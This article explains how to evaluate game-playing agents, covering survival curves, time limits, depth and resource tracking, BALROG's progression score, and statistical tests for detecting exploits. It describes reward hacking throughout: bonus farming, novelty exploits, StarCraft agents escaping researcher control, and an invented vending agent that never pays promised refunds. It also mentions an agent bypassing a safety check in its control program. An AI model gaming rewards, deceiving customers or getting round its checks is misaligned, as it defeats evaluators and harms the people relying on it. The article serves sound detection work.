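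Agents that Küttler and colleagues trained to raise their score or explore the dungeon quickly learned not to eat rotten corpses, but food poisoning became a prominent cause of death again towards the end of training. The agents may have forgotten this lesson, survived long enough to get hungry, or killed more monsters and so found more corpses to eat. Counting deaths per corpse eaten would distinguish forgetting from finding more corpses, since an agent that eats more corpses with the same care dies of food poisoning more often but runs the same risk per corpse.

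Gnome lords, gnome kings, chameleons and mind flayers killed more of the agents later in training. Küttler and colleagues attribute this to the agents gaining levels and going deeper, so these deaths were a sign of progress. Chameleons may have been especially confusing because they keep turning into other creatures, including ones the agents had rarely seen. An evaluator who saw only that chameleons were killing more agents might conclude that the agents were getting worse.

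### How Atari researchers chose time limits

In the 2010s, researchers tested many learning agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 50 Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that some researchers ended training episodes when the player lost a life and others only when the game was over. Ending at the loss of a life might teach an agent to avoid dying, but it can also hurt performance and requires game-specific information. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over.

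They also objected to training agents for a fixed number of episodes. In many games, better agents last longer, so an agent that learned quickly also got more practice, which exaggerated its lead. Training for a fixed number of frames, or screen images, instead gave every agent the same amount of experience.

The maximum episode length also affected scores. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) noted that most recent papers stopped episodes after 30 minutes, while Machado and colleagues had used 5 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, good agents never died, so their scores were roughly proportional to the time allowed. An agent could score six times as much under the longer limit without playing any better. When several agents reached the limit, their scores were almost the same, and the small differences meant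 little.

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect on two agents, Rainbow and their improved version, Rainbow-IQN. They expressed each score as a percentage of the human world record, with random play as zero, and summarised the results for 58 games.

| Time limit | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
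| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No fixed limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow's mean score was 65 percent higher without a fixed limit than with a 5-minute limit, but its median was only 20 percent higher. Most of the gain in the mean therefore came from a few games that the agent could play for a very long time. In games it could play forever, its score had no upper bound, so the researchers counted it as 200 percent of the record. Rainbow-IQN scored higher than Rainbow under all three limits, but the number of games in which it beat the world record rose from none to four with longer limits.

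Removing the limit exposed a software bug in BattleZone and, less often, in Yars' Revenge. The bug left the game in a state where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the episode. One such episode could ruin a training run, so Toromanoff and colleagues proposed ending an episode after 5 minutes without reward, or after 100 hours in any case.

This rule stops agents that are stuck, but not agents that repeatedly collect the same reward. In Bank Heist, the agent learned that changing levels made bonuses reappear, so it kept collecting the same one until time ran out. Each bonus would restart the 5-minute clock. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The rule could also cut off a good player in a game where rewards are more than 5 minutes apart.

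The 5-minute limit also does not train passive agents to play. In Pitfall! and Tennis, random moves lose more points than they gain, and Machado and colleagues noted that many simpler agents learned to stay put. In Tennis, this could mean never serving, and the limit would then end the episode with a score of about zero.

### Agents that can see the clock

A time limit can change how an agent plays as well as how long it plays. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump earns one point, but the agent then loses a point for every step it spends in the trap. With a fixed time limit, the best strategy is to wait until the last step and jump. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left cannot learn this, and the best it can do is never jump.

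In another of their tasks, a car is stuck behind a slow queue and earns a reward only if it reaches an exit in time. At each step, staying in the queue is safe and gives the car a 50 percent chance of moving forward, while overtaking gives it an 80 percent chance but a 10 percent risk of crashing. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to vary how often they overtook, depending on the time left and the distance to the exit. A simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish".

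A hazard that rises shortly before the limit may therefore be a sign of good play, but only if the limit is part of the task. When researchers have added the limit for convenience, Pardo and colleagues recommend that training treat the rest of a cut-off episode as unknown, much as a survival curve does. The learning method adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed the limit, instead of counting that reward as zero. With this change, the one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

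Gymnasium's separate signals for termination and truncation now make it easier to tell which episodes a time limit cut short. The 2026 benchmarks XiangqiBench, BABA-Bench and Mind2Act World set limits mainly in moves, actions or decisions, so a faster computer does not give an agent a longer game. They also record which episodes reached a limit. This record and the length of each episode are enough to draw a survival curve.

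Per-move averages need similar care. Cerioli and colleagues measured how complicated Go positions were at each move, averaging only over games still in progress so that finished games would not pull the average towards zero. But the remaining games are not a random sample. By move 200, many one-sided professional games have ended in resignation, so a change in the average may reflect which games are left as well as changes in how players behave.

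## Tracking depth, resources and repeated actions

Episode length and cause of ending don't show what an agent did during play. A hero who survives 5,000 steps may have crossed eight levels or circled one room. To tell the difference, an evaluator needs a log with one row per step, recording the hero's position, level, score, health, food and money, and the agent's action. Some games already supply most of this. The NetHack Learning Environment (Küttler et al.) provides 25 numbers after every action, including the hero's position, depth, hit points, gold, hunger and score.

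### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes reaching each level | Episodes whose deepest level is at least *d*, divided by all episodes | Using the level where the hero died, which may be higher up |
| Depth against steps used | The step at which each episode first reached each level | Averaging only over the episodes that got there |
| Points per new level | Total score divided by total new levels, over all episodes | Averaging the ratio episode by episode, which fails when an episode has no new level |
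| Resources over time | Health, food or money at each step, one line per episode | Plotting only the average, which can hide sharp drops |
| Share of revisited states | 1 minus the number of distinct states divided by the number of steps | Defining "state" too finely or too coarsely |
| Longest run of ineffective actions | The most actions in a row after which nothing relevant changed | Counting deliberate waiting, turning or shooting |

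Games without numbered levels need milestones instead. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes how far its agent got by the milestones it passed: two cities, a maze-like cave and the first gym leader (a boss the player has to defeat). *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark built on Infocom's text adventures, places checkpoints along the route to the end of each game because the games' own scores reward exploration and cleverness as well as progress. In *Moonmist* and *Witness*, for example, a player can finish the game without the maximum score.

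Combining several milestones into one number requires judging their relative value. *AgenticSTS* (2026) tests language models on Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player climbs a tower. A win is worth 100 points, and any other run is worth one point per floor plus 17⅓ points per boss defeated. A run that beats two bosses and ends on floor 40 gets 74.7 points, almost half of them for the bosses. Because the boss weight is a judgement, the paper checks its comparisons with that weight 10 percent higher and lower.

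### A rising score with flat depth

Suppose agent E plays the dungeon game from the first section, which awards 100 points for each new level and 10 for each monster killed. The dungeon has ten levels, and the hero starts with enough food for 4,500 steps. The figures are invented.

| Step | Score | Deepest level | Monsters killed | Food left, in steps | New squares visited since the previous row |
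|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 220 | 2 | 12 | 3,500 | 550 |
| 2,000 | 410 | 2 | 31 | 2,500 | 80 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 2 | 50 | 1,500 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 790 | 2 | 69 | 500 | 10 |
| 4,800 | 940 | 2 | 84 | 0; fainting, then killed | 0 |

Depth stops rising before step 1,000, but the score keeps rising by 190 points every 1,000 steps, so a plot of score alone looks like steady progress. Over the 4,800-step episode, the agent visits 660 different squares, so about 86 percent of its steps are on squares it has already visited. It earns 940 points per new level, compared with about 130 for agent A, which descended until it died.

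The food column also shows when the hero no longer carries enough food to reach the bottom. If each level takes about 200 steps, getting from level 2 to level 10 takes about 1,600. The hero has enough food for that until step 2,900, when the score is about 580. More than a third of the final score comes after that step.

Before step 2,900, the same figures could describe sensible preparation. Küttler and colleagues mention BotHack, an older NetHack bot that repeatedly created and killed monsters called black puddings. This "pudding farming" strengthened its hero and made late fights much easier, until the game's developers changed the rules to prevent it. A plot of BotHack's score against depth would also have had a long flat stretch. But a hero who is preparing gets stronger and then descends while supplies last, so the evaluator should plot the hero's strength next to food and depth.

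The easiest way to preserve resources is to do nothing, so healthy resources alone are not evidence of good play. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of video games for language models, addresses this problem in its scoring of Darkest Dungeon, where four heroes fight through a series of rooms as their stress builds up. An agent can earn 40 points for clearing the fights, 30 for keeping heroes alive and 30 for keeping stress low, but the last two count only if it clears every fight. Without that condition, a party that refused to fight and built up no stress would get 60 points, while a party that won every fight but finished with one survivor and three-quarters of the maximum stress would get 55.

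### How rewards changed the first NetHack agents

In the first NetHack agents, these measures depended strongly on the reward used in training. Küttler and colleagues trained agents with the same method on several rewards: increases in the game score, unexplored squares uncovered, gold collected, and nutrition gained by eating. The table gives the average dungeon level and the average survival time, in steps, over the last 1,000 episodes.

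| Reward | Monk: level | Monk: steps | Valkyrie: level | Valkyrie: steps | Tourist: level | Tourist: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.4 | 932 | 4.8 | 908 | 1.1 | 795 |
| Exploration | 5.3 | 838 | 5.1 | 852 | 2.7 | 580 |
| Gold | 4.2 | 947 | 3.5 | 1,032 | 2.0 | 788 |
| Eating | 1.2 | 1,254 | 1.1 | 1,713 | 1.0 | 423 |

Agents rewarded for gold went down several levels because each new level holds more gold, even though depth itself was not rewarded. Valkyries rewarded for eating survived almost twice as long as those rewarded for score, but rarely left the first level. Long survival with little descent would suggest hiding in a test of progress through the dungeon, but here it was a reasonable way to earn the reward for eating.

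Steps per new level distinguish Monks trained for score from Monks trained to eat, but points per new level do not. The first group took about 210 steps per new level and the second about 6,000. The first group earned 748 points over 4.4 new levels, or 170 points per level, and the second earned 36 points over 0.2 new levels, or 180 points per level. The points ratios are close because the second group earned few points and reached few new levels.

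The tourists trained for score are harder to classify. They survived for a fairly long time near the entrance, as a camper would, but averaged only 11 points, compared with 71 for tourists trained to collect gold and 105 for those trained to explore. They had therefore failed to learn their own task rather than found a shortcut. When Küttler and colleagues added a bonus for unfamiliar situations, the score rose to 219 and the average depth to 2.6, while survival fell to 490 steps, so shorter episodes were a sign of improvement in this case.

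#### Eating everything at once

Küttler and colleagues describe a shortcut in which a monk or tourist eats all its starting food at once and risks choking. Average nutrition gained per episode would not distinguish this from regular meals, but a plot of nutrition over time would. With the shortcut, nutrition would jump in the first few steps and then fall steadily, while a hero who hunts for food would have many smaller rises.

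Tourists trained to eat survived 423 steps, little more than half as long as those trained for score. Choking could explain this, but tourists are also weak fighters. Monks also start with food, and they lived longer when trained to eat. A breakdown of causes of death by role and reward would help show whether choking was the cause.

The controls may also have affected what the agents ate. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) explains that a NetHack agent must follow the "eat" command with the letter of an item in its pack, and that the restricted set of actions in the score task often does not include that letter. An agent may starve while carrying food it cannot select. The paper avoids this problem by picking one of the available items at random after every "eat" command. Evaluators should therefore confirm that an agent can use a resource before they interpret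 its failure to do so.

### Bumping into walls and going back and forth

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether repeated actions distinguish winning from losing play. Nine language models played six small arcade and puzzle games, such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each model played five levels of each game, five times per level. Six of the models then played all of these again with a record of earlier moves in their instructions. Four of the 2,250 episodes had empty logs, leaving 2,246 for analysis.

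| Average per episode | 347 wins | 1,899 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the position did not change | 46.4% | 62.4% |
| The same, in the last quarter of the episode | 46.7% | 62.7% |
| Longest run of such steps | 14.1 | 136.5 |
| Steps that reversed the previous move | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| Different squares visited | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Squares visited, as a share of the smallest rectangle containing them | 68.8% | 71.1% |

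The longest run of steps without movement differs most, by a factor of almost ten. Li and colleagues describe these runs as wall-bumping and conclude that an agent caught in one cannot recover. Episode length could explain some of the difference, since a win ends play early and longer episodes allow longer runs. But it cannot explain all of it, because the failures also come in clusters. If an agent had a 62.4 percent chance of standing still on every step, independently of the step before, its longest run in 1,000 steps would average only about 13, far below the observed 136.

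The test probably encouraged these clusters. In the main setting, the models had no memory and received only the current state of the game. After walking into a wall, a model could receive almost the same description as before, with little in it to prompt a different move. An agent that can see its last few moves might stop repeating itself sooner.

Li and colleagues also measured how often losing agents were stuck in the last quarter of the episodes. The rate was practically the same as over the whole episode, so on average these agents were stuck just as often earlier on. The figures therefore don't seem to support the paper's inference that losing agents get stuck towards the end.

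The label "wall-bumping" is also too narrow for what the analysis counts, which is every step on which the agent's position did not change. That would include firing at an enemy in Aliens, one of the six games, or waiting for danger to pass, which may be why even winning agents "bumped" on nearly half their steps. Counting real collisions would require logging whether the agent tried to move.

#### Why winners reversed more often

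In these games, winners reversed their previous move slightly more often than losers, although an evaluator might take such reversals as a sign of confusion. Li and colleagues interpret them as active exploration, in which successful agents notice that a plan has failed and turn back. The researchers did not correct for testing six measures at once.

A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that losing agents moved less, so they had fewer moves to reverse. Winners changed position on 53.6 percent of their steps and reversed on 18.1 percent, so about 34 percent of their moves were reversals. Losers changed position on 37.6 percent of their steps and reversed on 15.1 percent, so they reversed a larger share of their moves, about 40 percent. These shares are approximate because they are calculated from averages over all episodes, but they show that the choice of denominator can change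 the conclusion.

Results from individual games also cast doubt on the idea that reversals are a good sign. Eight of the ten highest reversal rates came from RealSokoban, a set of difficult human-designed puzzles. In one level, Gemini 3 Flash reversed its previous move on 74.5 percent of steps. It won only 4 percent of its RealSokoban episodes, and Li and colleagues attribute the reversals there to pushing boxes around without a plan. A high reversal rate may therefore reflect exploration in one game and confusion in another. Before using it as a warning sign, an evaluator should compare reversal rates in wins and losses within each game and watch some episodes with high and low rates.

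Efficiency scores need the same check. The benchmark's overall score averages four components, one of which is higher when an episode takes fewer steps, so an agent that dies immediately scores well on that component. A separate measure, step efficiency, is defined using the average number of steps in winning episodes. But GPT-4o-mini's reported step efficiency in Aliens is 0.705 in a test where it won no games, so that figure cannot follow the stated definition.

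### New screens without new places

An agent trained to play Pokémon Red shows how much depends on the definition of a state. Its developer, Peter Whidden, told Dharna and colleagues that he stored shrunken images of past screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. At first this worked well, and the agent soon left the starting room. Outdoors, however, it stayed by the animated scenery, which produced new images more easily than a journey to the next town.

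This agent was rewarded for the number of new screens it saw, so that count would have made it look like an excellent explorer. Its share of revisited states is low if a state is defined as a screen, but close to 100 percent if a state is defined as a position on the map. Plotting the counts of new screens and new positions together would expose the problem within one episode, since the first would keep rising while the second levelled off.

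Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, but a threshold set too high can miss real discoveries, such as a door that looks much like others. Dharna and colleagues warn that replacing images with descriptions such as "flowers present" could leave the same problem, because the agent might find new ways to produce unusual descriptions. Measurements are safer when they use something the training reward does not, such as map positions or milestones.

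A novelty reward can help when it supplements another reward. In NetHack, a bonus for unfamiliar situations helped agents that played the Tourist role and were trained for score. When Küttler and colleagues trained agents on that bonus alone, the agents made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when it was the same in every episode.

Ineffective actions are also harder to count in Pokémon. According to *PokeRL* (2026), a project that trains agents on the early part of the game, moving in a new direction takes two button presses, one to turn and one to step. A measure based only on position would count every turn as a wasted action. Adding the direction the character faces to the measure solves this.

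### When the money stops coming in

In business simulations, money has the same role as food and score in a dungeon game. In Vending-Bench, for example, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and it is ranked by how much money it makes. The final balance cannot show whether the model kept working throughout the run. In an invented example, two agents each start with $500, pay $2 a day and make $1.50 on each item sold.

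| Day | Agent F: balance | Agent F: items sold since the previous row | Agent G: balance | Agent G: items sold since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,300 | 600 | $625 | 150 |
| 100 | $1,200 | 0 | $750 | 150 |
| 150 | $1,100 | 0 | $875 | 150 |
| 200 | $1,000 | 0 | $1,000 | 150 |

Both finish with $1,000. F did all its business in the first 50 days, and its balance then fell by exactly the daily fee each day. This straight decline is easy to detect automatically. The date of the last sale shows when the agent stopped working, although the evaluator should check whether the machine was empty, the supplier had failed to deliver or the agent had stopped acting.

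Misconduct can be harder to see because it may raise the balance. Suppose a third agent sells as many items as G but promises unhappy customers $200 in refunds and never pays them. It finishes with $200 more than an honest agent with the same sales and complaints. Its sales figures look normal, and the higher balance could be mistaken for good management. To find the unpaid refunds, the evaluator has to match each promise in the agent's messages with a payment in the accounts. The same method works for unpaid suppliers and for goods that customers paid for but never received.

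### BALROG's progression score

NetHack's score rewards farming, so Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, used human games to build a different measure. For each dungeon level, they calculated how often people who reached it went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which measures how strong the hero has become. An episode's progression is the value for the deepest dungeon level or the highest experience level it reached, whichever is higher. The starting level counts as 0 percent and winning as 100 percent.

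The value of a given dungeon level is *w*/*r*, where *w* is the share of human games that end in a win and *r* is the share that reach that level. This works because every winner has to go at least that deep. In *Dungeons and Data*, the collection that Paglieri and colleagues used, people won 1.46 percent of games and entered Gehennom in 2.06 percent, so entering Gehennom would be worth about 71 percent. The first few levels are worth very little, because most players who reach them still lose.

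The first language models tested scored close to zero on this scale. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57 percent over five runs. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, lists an average of 0.37 percent for GPT-4o, with a standard error of 0.37. The average and standard error are equal only when a single run scores above zero, so one run must have earned about 1.85 percent and the other four nothing. With so few runs, finding one staircase by luck can determine a model's rank.

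A score of zero can also hide early termination. Climbing the stairs on level 1 takes the hero out of the dungeon and ends the game. Paglieri and colleagues compared what models knew with how they played and found that six of seven made this mistake, including some that had correctly described the danger when asked. An episode that ends this way gets the same progression as one where a monster kills the hero on level 1, but the two can be told apart by the recorded cause of ending.

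#### Could an agent score well by rushing downstairs?

The progression score treats an agent on level 11 as having roughly the same prospects as a person who got there. People who reach level 11 have usually gained experience and equipment on the way, while an agent that heads straight down may have neither. Because the score uses the higher of the two values, the agent's weakness does not lower the score.

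*Agent Plasticity* (October 2026) tests whether agents improve by learning from their own earlier attempts. In an early NetHack game, Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 while its hero was at experience level 1. With 3 of the hero's 18 hit points left, Claude prayed for help, bypassing a safety check in its own control program, and the hero died with a score of 576.

The paper does not give a BALROG progression for this game, but the formula allows a rough estimate. If one in ten human games reached level 11, the progression would be about 15 percent, nine times o1-preview's average, and if one in five did, it would be about 7 percent. Yet the hero's chance of winning was close to zero. Rushing can therefore inflate the progression score considerably, even if the agent is trying to make progress rather than exploit the measure. BALROG's instructions to find the stairs down and get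 as far as possible may encourage rushing.

In a later game, with more experience, the agent waited until its hero had 8 of 94 hit points before praying. The prayer fully healed the hero, and the agent played on to score 25,822 points, about 45 times as many as in the first game. These are two selected games, not averages, but the improvement is clear from the ordinary game score, while much of it might not have shown in a measure of depth alone.

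A hero can also take the opposite shortcut by staying near the entrance and fighting weak monsters to gain experience levels, which count even if the hero never descends. The table compares three invented heroes, with invented progression values for the levels they reached.

| Hero | Value for dungeon level | Value for experience level | Higher value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes downstairs | 12% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
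| Stays near the entrance | 2% | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| Gets stronger while descending | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

BALROG's rule puts the third hero last, while using the lower value puts it first. However, the lower value can underrate some strong players, who deliberately delay gaining experience. Küttler and colleagues note that this keeps the monsters the game creates weaker. It would be better to estimate the chance of winning from both levels together, using human games in which players reached the same depth with a similar hero. Such games may be rare for a hero at experience level 1 on dungeon level 11, so that estimate would be uncertain.

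The hero's route also matters, because a hero deep in a side branch such as the Gnomish Mines has a high level number but has left the route to the Amulet. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which tests language agents that use skills written as code, notes that heroes may enter such branches or backtrack. It uses BALROG's progression as its main measure of progress in NetHack and also reports the game score. The NetHack Learning Environment records which branch the hero is in, so evaluators can calculate depth separately for each branch. They can also record the hero's experience level and health on first reaching each dungeon level, and how long the hero survived there. A hero who arrives weak and dies within a few steps has probably rushed.

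## Testing whether an unusual pattern is an exploit

An agent that spends 5,000 steps near the entrance may be farming, but chance, an unusual mix of starting conditions or a software fault can produce the same figures. Evaluators should therefore confirm that a pattern is real before looking for its cause. They can confirm it by comparing the agent with other players. Finding the cause usually takes recordings and experiments as well.

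### Choosing a comparison group

No episode length or depth is suspicious in itself, only in relation to how others play the same game.

| Comparison group | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Showing how players normally approach the game | They get tired or bored, and may have different tools |
| A trusted agent, whose play evaluators have already checked | Comparing play under identical conditions | A better agent will also differ from it |
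| Earlier versions of the same agent | Finding out when the behaviour changed | The shortcut may have been there from the start |
| Random play | Showing what takes no skill | Rarely gets far into the game |
| A script that follows the suspected shortcut | Testing for that shortcut | Misses every other shortcut |

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four simulated environments with flawed rewards and trained agents of varying capability in them. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse by the true measure. Sometimes the change was sudden, and a slightly more capable agent behaved completely differently. The researchers then tried to detect such agents by measuring how far their choices of action differed from a trusted agent's. Different detectors did best in different tasks, so an evaluator could not rely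 on any one of them. It also helps to calculate the same statistics for every saved version of an agent, because a sudden shift appears as a jump between two versions.

An agent that performs worse than random play is worth investigating, because inexperience alone rarely explains such a result. In DERAIL's paired tasks, comparison with random play revealed implementations that prolonged episodes they should have ended.

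*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that evaluators could adapt to compare an agent with a script. The researchers studied people and language agents in three small games, each with a tempting but short-sighted strategy. In Othello on a six-by-six board, that strategy is to flip as many discs as possible every turn. A search program rates each legal move, and the researchers select the positions where the best move is rated higher than the tempting one by a set margin. "Greedy trap avoidance" is the share of those positions in which the player chose a move rated higher than the tempting one.

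An evaluator could replace the tempting move in greedy trap avoidance with a suspected shortcut, such as attacking the nearest weak monster. The score alone would not identify farming, because any equally bad or worse move counts as a failure. An agent that scores 30 percent might be following the shortcut the other 70 percent of the time, or it might be making a variety of mistakes. The evaluator could distinguish the two by counting how often the agent's move matches the shortcut.

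The human players' experience also affects the comparison. Guo and colleagues found that people moved fairly steadily from short-sighted to far-sighted play as they repeated a game, while the agents' gains were often temporary. An agent that looks normal next to beginners may therefore look unusual next to experienced players.

### People and agents in Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language agents in 20 new text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work does not. Agents repeated each game for five or ten episodes, and most could use what they had learned in earlier episodes. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, with extra pay for the highest scores.

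Whether students or agents score higher depends on which students are counted. The best student in each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, where 100 is the game's reference score, and no agent matched that. The average for all eligible students was 43.6, lower than all but one agent configuration. Picking the best of more than 20 people also gives luck more influence than averaging an agent's three trials.

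The researchers compared behaviour in the ten games that stay the same from one episode to the next, using the three best students in each game and six agent configurations based on Claude Opus 5. They measured the similarity between consecutive episodes as 2M/(a + b), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of actions in the two episodes and *M* is the number of actions in matching stretches, so identical episodes score 1.

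| | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of consecutive episodes | 0.54 (150 pairs) | 0.66 (918 pairs) |
| New personal best immediately after a drop in score | 13 of 39 (33%) | 52 of 238 (22%) |

Li and colleagues suggest that people more often change strategy and recover from setbacks, while agents more often repeat a reliable plan that may not be the best. The similarity figures are consistent with this, but they measure repeated actions rather than strategies, and an agent that repeats a nearly perfect plan is playing well.

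The evidence on recovery is weaker. Even if all 277 observations were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 12 percent of the time. The researchers point out that the observations are not independent, because the same student or agent run contributes several. They also selected students by their highest score, which favours records with a late personal best, but did not select agent runs that way. One of the six agent configurations kept no memory of earlier episodes, so it could not learn from a setback.

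Agents and students also used different tools in Model Auditor, where players work out the rules of an unfamiliar machine. Some agents wrote programs to test their theories, while the students played without code. The two best students almost stopped testing the machine after a few episodes. One made 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests in successive episodes, and the other made 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. It is unclear from the records whether they stopped because of effort, confidence or frustration. An agent that stopped testing in the same way would appear to have quit early, so human play is not always a good standard for persistence.

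### Comparing like with like

A change in the mix of starting conditions can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, an evaluator compares two versions of a NetHack agent.

| Role | Old version: episodes | Old version: mean steps | New version: episodes | New version: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkyrie | 80 | 3,000 | 40 | 3,200 |
| Tourist | 20 | 500 | 60 | 600 |
| Both | 100 | 2,500 | 100 | 1,640 |

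The new version lasts longer in both roles, yet its overall mean is 34 percent lower because it happened to play as a tourist more often. Someone who looked only at the bottom row might suspect early termination. Giving both versions the same seeds is the best protection against this mistake. If that is impossible, the evaluator should compare them role by role.

Comparing whole distributions instead of single averages also helps. For each agent, the evaluator can plot the share of episodes that scored no more than each value, then look for the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 60 percent of a trusted agent's valkyries and 97 percent of a suspected agent's score below 6,500, the gap at that score is 37 percentage points, even if the two medians are identical.

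### A permutation test in six steps

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Suppose a suspected agent and a trusted agent each play four episodes as a valkyrie. The suspected agent's episodes last 900, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,500 steps, and the trusted agent's last 1,400, 1,800, 2,100 and 2,600.

1. Choose a statistic before looking at the results. Here it is the difference in mean length, in either direction.
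2. Calculate it for the real data: 1,975 − 1,175 = 800 steps.
3. Pool the eight lengths and divide them into two new groups of four, ignoring which agent produced them.
4. Calculate the difference between the means of the new groups.
5. Repeat this for every possible division, or for several thousand random ones if there are too many.
6. Find the share of divisions with a difference of at least 800 steps. This share is the p-value.

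There are 70 ways to divide eight episodes into two groups of four, and four of them give a difference of 800 steps or more. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 5.7 percent, slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold. Counting only differences in which the suspected agent's episodes were shorter would give 2/70, or 2.9 percent, but this is legitimate only if the evaluator decided to do so before seeing the results.

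The shuffling should follow the design of the study. If the agents played several roles, the evaluator should shuffle episodes only within each role. If they played the same seeds, the evaluator should only swap the two results for each seed. If one person or run contributed several related episodes, as in Learn2Play Bench, the evaluator should keep those episodes together when shuffling.

A claim about a training method needs several training runs, however many episodes each run includes. With two runs per method, a permutation test has only six ways to assign the four runs to the two methods. Swapping the method labels doesn't change the size of the difference, so at least two of the six assignments match the observed result, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/6, or about 33 percent. Shuffling individual episodes would test only whether the particular agents from those runs differ.

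### Why most alarms can be false

At the 5 percent significance level, a single test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The GVGAI-LLM study compared six measures without a correction, which would give a chance of about 26 percent if the tests were independent.

The simplest way to correct for multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.25 percent, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent. This is stricter than necessary when the statistics are correlated, as episode length and gold collected usually are. Another option is to search for patterns in half of the episodes and then test only the most suspicious one on the other half.

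Rare exploits cause a different problem for a detector that checks episodes one at a time, because most of the episodes it flags may be normal. Suppose it catches 80 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal episodes. The table shows how it would perform on 10,000 episodes.

| Share of episodes with an exploit | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
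| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

If 1 percent of episodes contain an exploit, about six in seven alarms are false. A second detector with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct alarms to 72 percent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Two detectors that both react to long episodes would not meet that condition.

The total number of alarms can show that something unusual is happening even when individual alarms don't reveal which episodes are responsible. Without any exploits, the detector would flag about 500 of 10,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of about 22. In the first row of the table it flags 575, which is too many to attribute to chance. This inference works only if the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate precisely, since a true rate of 5.75 percent would produce about the same total without any exploits.

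### Watching the tail and the middle

Once a difference appears to be real, the quickest way to look for its cause is to watch some episodes. The evaluator should mix episodes from the suspicious tail of the distribution with episodes from the middle, and not tell the viewers which are which, because viewers who expect an exploit may see one in ordinary play. If a behaviour they suspect is just as common in the middle episodes, it does not explain the tail.

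An evaluator who watches only a few episodes will often miss a rare exploit. If the exploit occurs in a share *p* of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen episodes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it occurs in 1 percent of episodes, watching 20 gives an 18 percent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who watches 60 and finds nothing can be about 95 percent confident that the exploit occurs in fewer than 5 percent of episodes.

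Recordings can also reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to measure. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which rewards rose as though the agents were learning to fight. When the team looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's own computer player then took over and fought well. A log of which program issued each command would have exposed this, but few people would have thought to keep one.

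### Changing the suspected rule

A recording can suggest which rule an agent is exploiting, and an experiment can test the suggestion. In CoastRunners, for example, researchers could stop the three targets in the lagoon from reappearing. They could then run the test in two ways:

- Let the existing agent play under the new rule without further training. This shows how much of its score came from the targets, but the agent may keep circling out of habit.
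- Train a new agent under the new rule. If the reappearing targets caused the circling, the new agent should do something else.

Changing one rule at a time is best. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek game whose playing area had no boundary. Hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and penalised agents for going too far outside the area. The running stopped, but both changes address the same behaviour, so the result does not show whether the penalty was necessary. The agents later found new exploits, such as riding on boxes and pushing ramps through the boundary walls.

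Changing a task's rules can create behaviour as well as remove it. In the usual version of one simulated walking task, an episode ends when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed this limit while searching for as many different ways of walking as possible. They recorded what fraction of the time each foot touched the ground and assumed that zero was impossible. But the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

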